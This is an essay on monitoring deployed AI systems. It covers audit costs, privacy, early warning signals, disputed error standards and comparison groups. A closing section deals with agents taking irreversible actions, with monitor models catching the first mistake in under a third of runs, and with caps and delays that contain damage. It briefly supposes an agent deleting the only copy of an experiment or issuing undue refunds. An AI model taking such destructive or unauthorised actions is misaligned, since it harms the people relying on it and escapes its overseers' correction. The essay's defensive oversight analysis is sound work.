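People who run deployed AI systems say that ground truth is often the hardest thing to get. In 2025, a center at the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises what participants said and reviews 87 papers. It reports that correct answers for live cases are often late, costly or unavailable, that participants saw no agreed standards to monitor against, and that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its price. It focuses more on problems than solutions, and doesn't prescribe sample sizes.

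The objection that audits cost too much is strongest when an expert must review each case. If each review takes half an hour, 300 cases take 150 hours, which is a lot for a small clinic but very little for a national agency. An organisation that can't audit 300 cases can audit 60 and acknowledge that its error rate could be as high as 5% even if it finds no errors. Asking users for feedback costs less, but workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore such requests unless they are unhappy.

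Sometimes the organisation has destroyed the evidence, as Nabla did when it erased recordings of medical visits. Rao and colleagues accept that monitoring can threaten privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and delete each one after an auditor has compared it with the notes.

When it takes a long time to learn whether a system was right, early signals can reveal some failures sooner. Kelly and colleagues could tell that a recall rate of 12% was wrong without knowing who had cancer, so they could act in two weeks instead of 39 months. But a recall rate can look normal while the system recalls the wrong women. The rate also varied widely from week to week, which makes gradual changes hard to detect. Having human readers assess the same mammograms helped, because a change in the mix of patients would affect both the readers and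 the software.

Disagreement over what counts as an error, which greatly affected Fox and colleagues' results, is harder to remove. An organisation can set its standard in advance, have two auditors apply it separately, and publish the results under both a stricter and a looser reading. The absolute error rate will remain debatable, but changes over time will still be informative if the standard stays the same.

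Comparison groups raise an ethical objection because they can deprive some people of a better process or expose them to a worse one. MASAI largely avoided this because its control group received the screening Swedish women would have had anyway. A benefits agency could send a random sample of flagged claims to an investigator before making any accusation, which would give those claimants more protection than the others. Random lending is more troubling because a borrower who can't repay is harmed along with the lender. A lender could limit the experiment to small loans and to applicants who only just missed the threshold, but it would learn little about those far below it.

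### Limits on actions that nobody can undo

An audit finds errors after they happen, which is too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of an experiment. To stop the agent in time, a second model monitoring it would have to spot the mistake as it happens. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models the records of agents' runs and asked them to find the first mistake. At best, the models found it in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A small model the team trained for this task did better, but the leading models' results suggest that a general-purpose monitor would often miss the moment to intervene.

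Limits on what an agent may do can contain damage even when nobody recognises a mistake. An organisation can withhold permission to delete files, or move deleted files to a holding area for 30 days. It can delay large payments by a day and cap the total that an agent pays out. A cap also limits the losses that can build up between audits. If an agent can refund at most $5,000 a day, undue refunds can't exceed about $150,000 between reports when auditors report monthly, or $35,000 when they report weekly.

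These limits make the agent slower and less useful, and if they require human approval, reviewers can again stop looking. Delays and backups are often better because they leave time to correct mistakes without asking anyone to approve hundreds of routine actions. But a delay only helps if someone checks during it, and some actions that look minor can't be reversed, such as sending an email that reveals a patient's diagnosis. Limits also can't prevent omissions, such as a refund the agent never issues or a cancer that nobody follows up, because there is no action to block.
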